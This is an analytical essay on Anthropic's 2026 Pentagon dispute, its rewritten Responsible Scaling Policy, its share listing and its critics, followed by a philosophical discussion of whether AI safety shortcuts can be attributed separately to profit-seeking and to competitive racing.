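In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to promise not to use the company's AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions, in line with Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use". In late February 2026 Anthropic rejected those terms, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military work.

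The full $200 million contract was worth about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives as $16.8 billion, though sales were lower in February. The designation put much more revenue at risk, because companies that work for the military might stop using Claude. In March Anthropic told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

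In August a federal court in California found that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

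### The pause pledge

On 24 February, the same week it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public promise not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omits that commitment.

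The old commitment was weaker than it sounded. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same dangerous abilities without equivalent safeguards. The first version of the policy, in 2023, had allowed this only in an extreme emergency.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
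|---|---|---|
| Main commitment | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | A list of plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic adopts the strongest measures only if others do or if it has a clear lead |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Required once a model can dramatically speed up AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
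| A model that can replace an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No specific requirement |
| Reports on overall risk | None | Every three to six months |

Anthropic justified the change by pointing to its rivals. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and more careful developers would "lose their ability to do safety research". Anthropic therefore recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that he did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise*, 2026).

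This is a racing argument in the strict sense, because the downside of a pause depends on what others do during it. Anthropic doesn't mention lost sales as a reason, though it acknowledges elsewhere in the policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

Williams and Freund describe a second justification. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability could trigger very expensive precautions or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. Anthropic's log of policy changes suggests this had become a practical problem. On 10 February the company concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one. A critic could say Anthropic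 raised the threshold just as it was about to cross it. In its defence, Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, even though it believed the old policy did not yet require one.

It is hard to say whether dropping the pledge was a safety shortcut. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was giving up a future precaution rather than skipping one already due. It also argued that pausing while other developers continued might make the world less safe, and a developer that believes this doesn't expect to raise the risk by continuing. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They still came to view the new policy more favourably, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, promised more transparency and was honest about a commitment it probably would not have kept.

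Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, worries that without a firm commitment the company will not maintain the practical ability to pause. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, warns of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives developers a reason to loosen them further.

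### The share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. Its value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day but had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

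The buyers got little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the financial regulator, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. A company belonging to the seven founders holds a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders on those matters even if they all agree.

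The Trust's power is also limited because, according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule it. If enough founders leave, the Trust will end up running the company, but Mowshowitz thinks it is there more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Since April, the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors must also consider the people the company affects. This structure allows them to give up profit for safety but doesn't specify how much. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) said the arrangements leave Anthropic wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. OpenAI's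 conditions are stricter on paper, because its directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions.

Even if Anthropic's founders can outvote other shareholders, those shareholders still have influence because the company needs their money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet them only if its sales grow enormously or investors provide much more money. A low share price would make new capital more expensive and reduce the value of employees' shares.

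According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), the founders have promised to donate 80 per cent of their equity. At the offer price, the donated equity would be worth $112 billion and the remainder $28 billion, an average of $4 billion per founder. The pledge weakens the case that they are after personal wealth, but they still have an interest in the share price, since a higher price also means more money for the causes they support.

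### Giving up money but not a place in the race

One reading of these decisions is that Anthropic will sacrifice revenue for its principles as long as it does not fall behind. If so, it will refuse particular customers or uses, spend money on safety and accept outside scrutiny, but avoid promising to slow down alone. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and dropped the pause pledge in the same week, which fits this reading well. Amodei's plan from September also fits, because Anthropic accepted outside evaluators at once but made slower development depend on other companies. Mowshowitz finds the same condition in the registration document.

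On this reading, Anthropic sold shares to pay for the race. But by Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion. Some of the shares on offer also belonged to existing investors, who kept the proceeds. Anthropic's huge commitments to buy computing power explain why it might still want more money, but they do not show that it sold shares only to keep up with competitors.

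The Pentagon case is also weaker evidence than it looks. The contract was a small part of Anthropic's business, and the company may not have expected the Pentagon to respond so severely. Losing the military as a customer could hurt Anthropic's position in the race as well as its income, because a rival that accepts the terms gains influence over how the government uses AI. Continuing the lawsuits after the designation is better evidence that Anthropic was willing to accept losses to keep its limits, although winning would also restore its access to government business.

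Money and position in the race may be impossible to trade off against each other for long. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If so, protecting its place in the race also protects its future profits, and its willingness to give up a little revenue now does not show that it cares less about money than about winning.

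### Protecting a reputation that sells

A more sceptical reading is that Anthropic's caution is valuable because customers, employees and investors like it. A company that was cautious for this reason would take a public stand when the issue was popular and the losses were tolerable, and drop promises that became too burdensome. It would refuse to help with mass surveillance, which many customers would object to, but abandon a pledge that might one day stop it from releasing its best product.

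Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a similar view. Khlaaf accuses Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" as marketing, and of neglecting the harm that current chatbots cause while it focuses on future catastrophes. Claude has already helped people commit fraud and write malicious software.

Reputation management does not easily explain how Anthropic dropped the pledge. It could have left the commitment in place and relied on the footnote if needed. Instead it announced a change that was bound to look bad, and Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in its commitments as a result. Anthropic may have judged that breaking the pledge later would look worse, but if that counts as protecting its reputation, almost any decision could.

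The company's structure does not fit perfectly either. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that its public-benefit status could lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Anthropic kept that status and gave up none of the founders' control to attract buyers. It still raised a record sum, so it could evidently afford any discount. Its warning to investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks is weaker evidence of sincerity, because companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks.

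Even if the sceptics are right, a reputation for safety can make products safer. The travel agencies in Tsoy's model also invest in reliability because it wins them customers. But customers notice unreliable answers much more easily than a missing precaution against a catastrophe that has not happened.

### Staying at the frontier for safety's sake

Anthropic defends its behaviour with an argument that OpenAI also used in its 2018 charter. According to this argument, somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not the most careful developers take part. Safety researchers need access to the most capable models, because the dangers they study may not appear in weaker ones. Governments and other companies also take more notice of a successful developer. A careful company that paused alone would therefore lose its chance to make the technology safer.

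The argument implies that Anthropic is racing to gain influence over how people develop and use AI, and that profit matters because it pays for staying at the frontier. A company that followed this reasoning consistently would support rules that bound both itself and its rivals, share what it learned about safety, and use any large lead to be more careful. Under the new policy, a clear lead is one of the situations in which Anthropic would adopt stronger safeguards.

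There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced other companies and lawmakers. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first scaling policy, and that such frameworks later helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar policies. But Anthropic had this influence when it was still promising to pause. Williams and Freund fear that rivals that copied the pledge may now copy its removal. The example also doesn't show that a company needs the best model to have influence, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered the best when Anthropic published that policy in 2023.

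Anthropic's record on regulation is disputed. The company has called for industry-wide rules, and Amodei proposed government agreements on the pace of development. Williams and Freund think its efforts fall short of what its own argument requires, though they allow for the difficult political climate. The Center for AI Safety accuses it of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. If that is true, it counts against this reading more than anything in the scaling policy does, because industry-wide rules would remove Anthropic's stated reason for not slowing down.

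The argument can also make a race worse when more than one company believes it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon attributed this to their belief that no competitor would be as responsible. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that distrusts its rivals this way has high enmity, so it will accept more danger to beat them. Altman made a similar case for OpenAI in 2015, arguing that Google should not be left in charge.

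It is uncertain how much one lab would achieve by pausing alone. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab does about a quarter as much good as restraint by all three. This supports Anthropic's claim that common rules would work much better, but not the stronger claim that slowing down alone would be useless or harmful.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate in economics Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Max Tegmark, who has long campaigned for slower AI development, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible. A few signers run or have founded other AI companies.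 The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

The statement mainly accuses Anthropic of racing and seeking power. Anthropic warns that AI capable of improving itself could escape human control, the signers write, "yet races to build it first". They urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Money comes up mostly when they accuse Anthropic of advertising its concern for safety to attract investors, while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. An introduction above the statement mentions "commercial and political ambitions" together.

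Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, quotes a statement in which Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This criticism applies even if Anthropic's leaders are not greedy. It is strongest if they sincerely believe they must stay at the frontier, because more generous founders or weaker shareholders would then not slow them down. The accusation about safety branding better fits a company protecting its reputation. People who signed the same statement may therefore disagree about why Anthropic behaves as it does.

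Anthropic's published defence addresses the general criticism more than the particular charges. A spokesperson told Nolan the company had tried to show that a careful developer can also do well in business, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". This describes a race to the top, in which rivalry and profit both encourage caution. The defence does not explain why Anthropic needs to be among the first to build self-improving AI, or respond to the alleged lobbying.

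### After the listing

By early December 2026, Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than three weeks, too short a time to compare its conduct before and after trading began. The comparison will be difficult even later, because Anthropic had been preparing to sell shares since at least June, and the prospect of new investors may have influenced its decisions before November. It already had private investors when it dropped the pause pledge in February.

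Google could serve as a rough control, because it was already a public company and faces many of the same competitors. If both companies shorten their safety tests over the next two years, growing competition is the more likely explanation. If only Anthropic does, its listing becomes a more plausible cause. Two companies are too few to settle the matter, and outsiders would need to know how thorough the tests were as well as how long they took. Anthropic's regular risk reports should help, although the company decides what to leave out of most of them.

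The Pentagon dispute is another test. If Anthropic accepts military uses that it refused in February, and what its rivals offer has not changed, pressure for revenue will be a plausible reason. It will also matter whether Anthropic delays a profitable model when its competitors do not, and whether the founders and employees ever overrule the Trust on a question of safety. A clear lead over every rival would be especially informative, because Anthropic would lose its main argument for not taking stronger precautions, while its shareholders would still have reasons to object to the cost.

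## Whether a shortcut can be divided into a profit share and a racing share

Better records might show whether selling shares changed how Anthropic tests its models, but not necessarily how much of a particular shortcut was due to profit and how much to racing. For many shortcuts, that question has no answer, however much outsiders learn about the company. The same difficulty arises in biology, where people have long argued over how much of a person's height or intelligence comes from genes and how much from upbringing.

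### When causes add up

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, by the geneticist Lewontin (2006; first published in 1974), compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks, because the wall needs both.

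In physics, an effect can sometimes be divided between its causes. Sober's 1988 essay *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. One law gives the gravitational force, another the electrical force, and the two forces add. If gravity pulls with three units of force and electricity with one in the same direction, gravity accounts for three-quarters of the acceleration.

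Some safety shortcuts could be divided this way. Suppose a company's finance department cancels two tests a year to save money, and its product team cancels three others to beat a competitor. If neither group's decisions affect the other's, profit accounts for two of the five shortcuts and racing for three. But in the opening example, the developer skipped a month of tests only because it both wanted money and had a rival. When a single decision depends on both pressures, they are more like the mortar and the bricks, and the shortcut can't be divided between them.

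Lewontin also distinguishes dividing up causes that work together from finding out which of two possible causes was at work. The second is often possible. PG&E, for example, had no rival for its gas customers, so racing against one cannot explain its missing inspections.

### Ten shortcuts a year

Consider an invented company that takes the following number of safety shortcuts a year:

| | No rival | Rival |
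|---|---|---|
| **Does not seek profit** | 1 | 3 |
| **Seeks profit** | 2 | 10 |

With both pressures, the company takes 10 shortcuts, nine more than it would with neither. Removing the rival would reduce the number to 2, preventing eight shortcuts. Removing the desire for profit would prevent seven. These add up to 15, although there are only nine extra shortcuts to prevent.

The sum is too large because it counts six shortcuts twice. Profit-seeking alone adds one shortcut, and a rival alone adds two. The other six happen only when both pressures are present, so removing either one prevents them.

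As in Gan's model, the share of each cause depends on which one is removed first. Removing racing first attributes eight shortcuts to racing and one to profit. Removing profit first attributes seven to profit and two to racing. Averaging the two orders gives profit (7 + 1)/2 = 4 and racing (8 + 2)/2 = 5, which add up to nine. This average is called the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide winnings among cooperating players.

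The Shapley value splits the six joint shortcuts equally, which gives profit four of the nine shortcuts and racing five. This does not mean that four of the shortcuts were about money and five about the rival. Nor does it predict the effect of a reform, because removing profit-seeking prevents seven shortcuts if the rival remains and one if the rival has already gone. Someone could instead split the joint shortcuts in proportion to the number each pressure causes alone, which would give profit three of the nine and racing six. Nothing in the company's conduct shows which rule is correct.

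People sometimes need to divide responsibility among causes anyway. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* considers whether courts could do this by comparing the causes of a harm, and examines several meanings of the claim that one cause was more important than another. But courts divide damages between defendants, so a company that acted from two motives would owe the same amount whatever share each motive had.

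For small changes, the effects of the two pressures are nearly additive. Suppose that weakening either pressure by a tenth has a tenth of the effect of removing it. Weakening the profit motive would then prevent 0.7 shortcuts a year, and weakening the rivalry would prevent 0.8. Doing both would prevent 1.44, slightly less than the sum of 1.5. A legislator considering two modest reforms could therefore reasonably ask which would achieve more. But Lewontin warns that such an approximation holds only near its starting point. Applied to reforms that removed both pressures, it would predict 15 fewer shortcuts a year from a company that takes only ten.

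### Dividing the differences between companies

Biologists tried to divide the variation in height across a population between genes and environment, because they could not divide one person's height that way. They used analysis of variance, a statistical method that attributes part of the differences between individuals to each factor. Researchers could do the same with AI companies, asking how much of the variation in their shortcuts is associated with having rivals and how much with seeking profit.

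Lewontin objects that the result depends on which individuals are in the population. The invented company shows how large this effect can be. Suppose many companies respond to the two pressures exactly as it does, and that having a rival is unrelated to seeking profit.

| Companies in the study | Variation due to racing | Variation due to profit | Variation due to the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
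| Half seek profit, half have rivals | 50% | 32% | 18% |
| Nine in ten seek profit, half have rivals | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| Half seek profit, nine in ten have rivals | 17% | 77% | 6% |

Racing accounts for between 17 and 86 per cent of the variation across the three studies, even though a rival has the same effect on each company in all of them. When nearly every company has a rival, racing accounts for little of the difference between companies.

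This matters for frontier developers because nearly all of them now have both investors and rivals. If all of them sought profit, profit-seeking would explain none of the differences between them, but removing it could still prevent seven shortcuts in ten. Lewontin makes the same point about genes. Even if they account for all the variation in a trait, a change in environment can still alter it completely. Otherwise, inherited metabolic disorders would be incurable.

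### Needing both pressures, or only one

Even if percentages are unreliable, it still makes sense to call both pressures causes. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, explains how with the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not enough to start the fire, which also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. It was not necessary either, since an overturned oil stove could have burned the house down instead. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler were together enough to cause the fire, and the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit.

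Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. When we say that the short circuit caused the fire, we usually mean that it was an INUS condition of the fire, that the other parts of its sufficient set were present, and that no sufficient set without the short circuit was present.

In the opening example, the developer's desire for money and the presence of a rival were both INUS conditions of the shortcut. So was the absence of a law requiring the tests, if the developer would have obeyed one. If we count only the two pressures, the Shapley value gives each a half. Adding the missing law reduces each share to a third, although nothing about the developer has changed. The percentage assigned to profit therefore depends partly on how many other causes the analyst counts.

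The opposite case is overdetermination, in which either of two causes would have been enough alone. Mackie describes lightning striking a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into the same spot, and two bullets from a firing squad hitting a man in the heart at once. Neither bullet was necessary for the man's death, but he would have lived if neither had hit him. Mackie thinks our ordinary idea of a cause is unclear in such cases, so we may decide for ourselves whether to say that each bullet killed him.

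A shortcut can be overdetermined too. Imagine a developer that would skip a test to start charging customers sooner even if it had no competitors. Its founders also want so badly to be first that they would skip the test for a model they meant to give away. The Shapley value cannot tell this developer from the one that needed both pressures:

| | Both pressures needed | Either pressure enough |
|---|---|---|
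| Does removing only the rivals prevent the shortcut? | Yes | No |
| Does removing only the profit motive prevent it? | Yes | No |
| Does removing both prevent it? | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley shares for profit and racing | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |

A government that knew only the shares could not tell whether it needed one reform or two. If it tried the reforms one at a time on the second developer, it would see no improvement from either and might wrongly conclude that neither pressure mattered.

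Geneticists face the same problem when they disable one group of genes and a second group takes over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, they can solve it by keeping the backup genes switched off while varying the first group. The equivalent for AI would be to check whether profit-seeking developers take more shortcuts than others when none of them has rivals, and then whether developers with rivals take more shortcuts than those without when none of them seeks profit.

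A backup cause need not reduce the responsibility of whoever acted. In another of Mackie's examples, Smith and Jones commit a crime for a criminal organisation whose head would otherwise have sent other members to do it. Mackie still counts their actions as a cause. AI executives often argue that if their company did not build a dangerous system, a less careful company would. Even if they are right, their company would be a cause of any harm its own system did, though it might do less good by stopping.

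### Whether there is only one cause

A more radical objection is that seeking profit among rivals is the same thing as racing, so there is nothing to divide. When a company in that position estimates what a delay would cost, it arrives at a single sum that already includes the customers it would lose.

When a company brings a release forward to keep its customers, the same act is both profit-seeking and racing, as the objection says. But the act still has two causes, the company's motive and its situation, and either could have been different. For example, a new rival can make a company lose more money by delaying without making it care more about profit.

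The philosopher James Woodward offers a more exact test, in which one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. He calls the right kind of change an intervention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his conditions for it. The intervention alone must determine the new state of the supposed cause. It must not affect the outcome except through that cause, or result from something that does, and it must leave the outcome's other causes unchanged. To show that two causes are both at work, we can therefore imagine changing each while holding the other fixed.

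Choi and colleagues compared firms that choose their release dates jointly with firms that choose them separately. Only the situation changed, and the dates differed. To change only the motive, we can keep the invented company's rival but replace the company's owners with people who do not care about money, which reduces its shortcuts from ten to three. Each change makes a difference while the other factor is held fixed, so there are two causes.

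Real reforms rarely meet Woodward's conditions. Turning one laboratory into a nonprofit might also take it out of the race, so nobody could attribute the whole decline in its shortcuts to the change of motive. Medical trials have the same problem when patients given an ineffective drug recover because they expect it to work.

A claim about causes can be true even when it is impossible to change the cause without also affecting the outcome in other ways. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but anything massive enough to move the moon might disturb the tides directly. Woodward argues that we can still use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if only the moon's pull changed. Economic models can be used similarly for AI companies, though they deserve much less trust than Newton's theory.

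Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* also requires a cause to have much the same effect however it is brought about. Temperature meets this requirement because the many molecular arrangements that give a gas the same temperature also give it nearly the same pressure. "Removing the profit motive" probably doesn't, because the effect depends on how it is done. OpenAI's original profit cap would have left most decisions about testing unchanged, while a rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions applies to every test. "Ending the race" is just as vague, since a merger and a common speed limit would do so in different ways. A claim that profit or racing caused a shortcut is much clearer if it specifies the change that would have prevented it.

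PG&E, which had no rival to beat, shows that profit can cause risk-taking directly. Even if profit mattered only because it makes companies race, as Stuart Russell's testimony about OpenAI suggested, it would still be an indirect cause.

### Why this company, and why this year

Most practical questions about causes involve a comparison, and these often have definite answers even when questions about shares do not. Mackie gives the example of a man with skin cancer. Asking what caused it may mean asking why he developed it now and not earlier, and the answer may be a dose of radiation. It may also mean asking why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, which the radiation cannot explain. Mackie calls the range of cases being compared the causal field.

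Suppose the invented company takes ten shortcuts this year, while a nonprofit with the same rivals takes three. If the two are otherwise alike, the company took seven more because it seeks profit. If the company took only two shortcuts last year, before it had rivals, it took eight more this year because rivals appeared. Both explanations are complete, even though they concern the same ten shortcuts, and neither requires dividing the ten between profit and racing.

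The protein research answered a similar question. Unlike structural genomics groups, ordinary laboratories rushed their work on important proteins, probably because their rewards depended more on publishing first.

Comparing one year with another works less well for OpenAI. Some testers had less time with o3 than with GPT-4. There is a reason for this, perhaps that more money and more competition were both needed, but it is not in the public record. The narrower question of GPT-4o's timing is easier to answer. OpenAI probably presented it when it did, rather than some weeks later, because of Google's conference.

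The choice of comparison can also rule out a cause in advance. Someone who compares frontier developers only with one another will never find that having rivals explains the difference, because they all have rivals. Comparing only this year with last year likewise hides a profit motive that has been there throughout. Mackie thinks it is generally arbitrary whether we treat a feature as a possible cause or as part of the background, as long as we do not treat it as both at once.

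### Why critics name profit and executives name rivals

People are fairly consistent about which factors they treat as background conditions rather than causes. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) describes an experiment in which participants read about a university receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message. She would have had one if either of them had not taken a pen. Yet participants' average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.8 for the assistant.

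To test whether participants were really saying whom they blamed, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people stories in which somebody or something broke a rule but nobody deserved blame for the result. In one, a patient recovered after a pharmacist properly approved a drug and a doctor approved it against hospital policy. Participants were more inclined to say that the doctor's decision caused the recovery (3.9, compared with 2.5 for the pharmacist's). In another, a machine short-circuited because two wires touched a battery when only one was supposed to. Participants rated the misplaced wire higher as a cause (4.9, compared with 2.7 for the other wire). Philosophers showed the same pattern.

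Hitchcock and Knobe conclude that when something goes wrong, people imagine that the unusual or improper part of the situation had been normal, and call that part the cause if the outcome would then have been different. They think this habit is useful because the abnormal part is generally a good thing to change. For example, stopping professors from taking pens is a better way to prevent a shortage than stopping the assistants, who are allowed to have them.

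If people think about AI companies in the same way, the cause they name will depend on what they consider normal. A critic who thinks nobody should develop a dangerous technology for money will see the profit motive as abnormal and competition as ordinary, which fits Karpf's emphasis on Amodei's commercial ambitions. An executive who thinks companies naturally seek profit will instead notice a reckless competitor, which fits Jared Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead." The critic and the executive could agree about everything that happened inside a company and still name different causes.

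Some critics don't name profit. The signers of the statement against Anthropic mainly accused it of racing. This also fits the theory, because they think racing contradicts the company's own warnings.

Executives also have a simpler reason to blame their rivals, since doing so makes their own decisions look forced. The experiments cannot rule out this motive, because the participants were judging strangers and had nothing to gain from their answers. Critics may prefer to blame greed because that story is easier to tell than one about incentives that trap everyone.

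Hitchcock and Knobe claim only that the habit generally points to good remedies, and it may not do so with AI. The factor that seems most improper could be harder to change, or changing it could achieve less. In the invented company, a critic who removed the profit motive would prevent seven shortcuts a year, and an executive who removed the rival would prevent eight. Both would have good reason to feel vindicated, but neither result would show that the other person had named the wrong cause.
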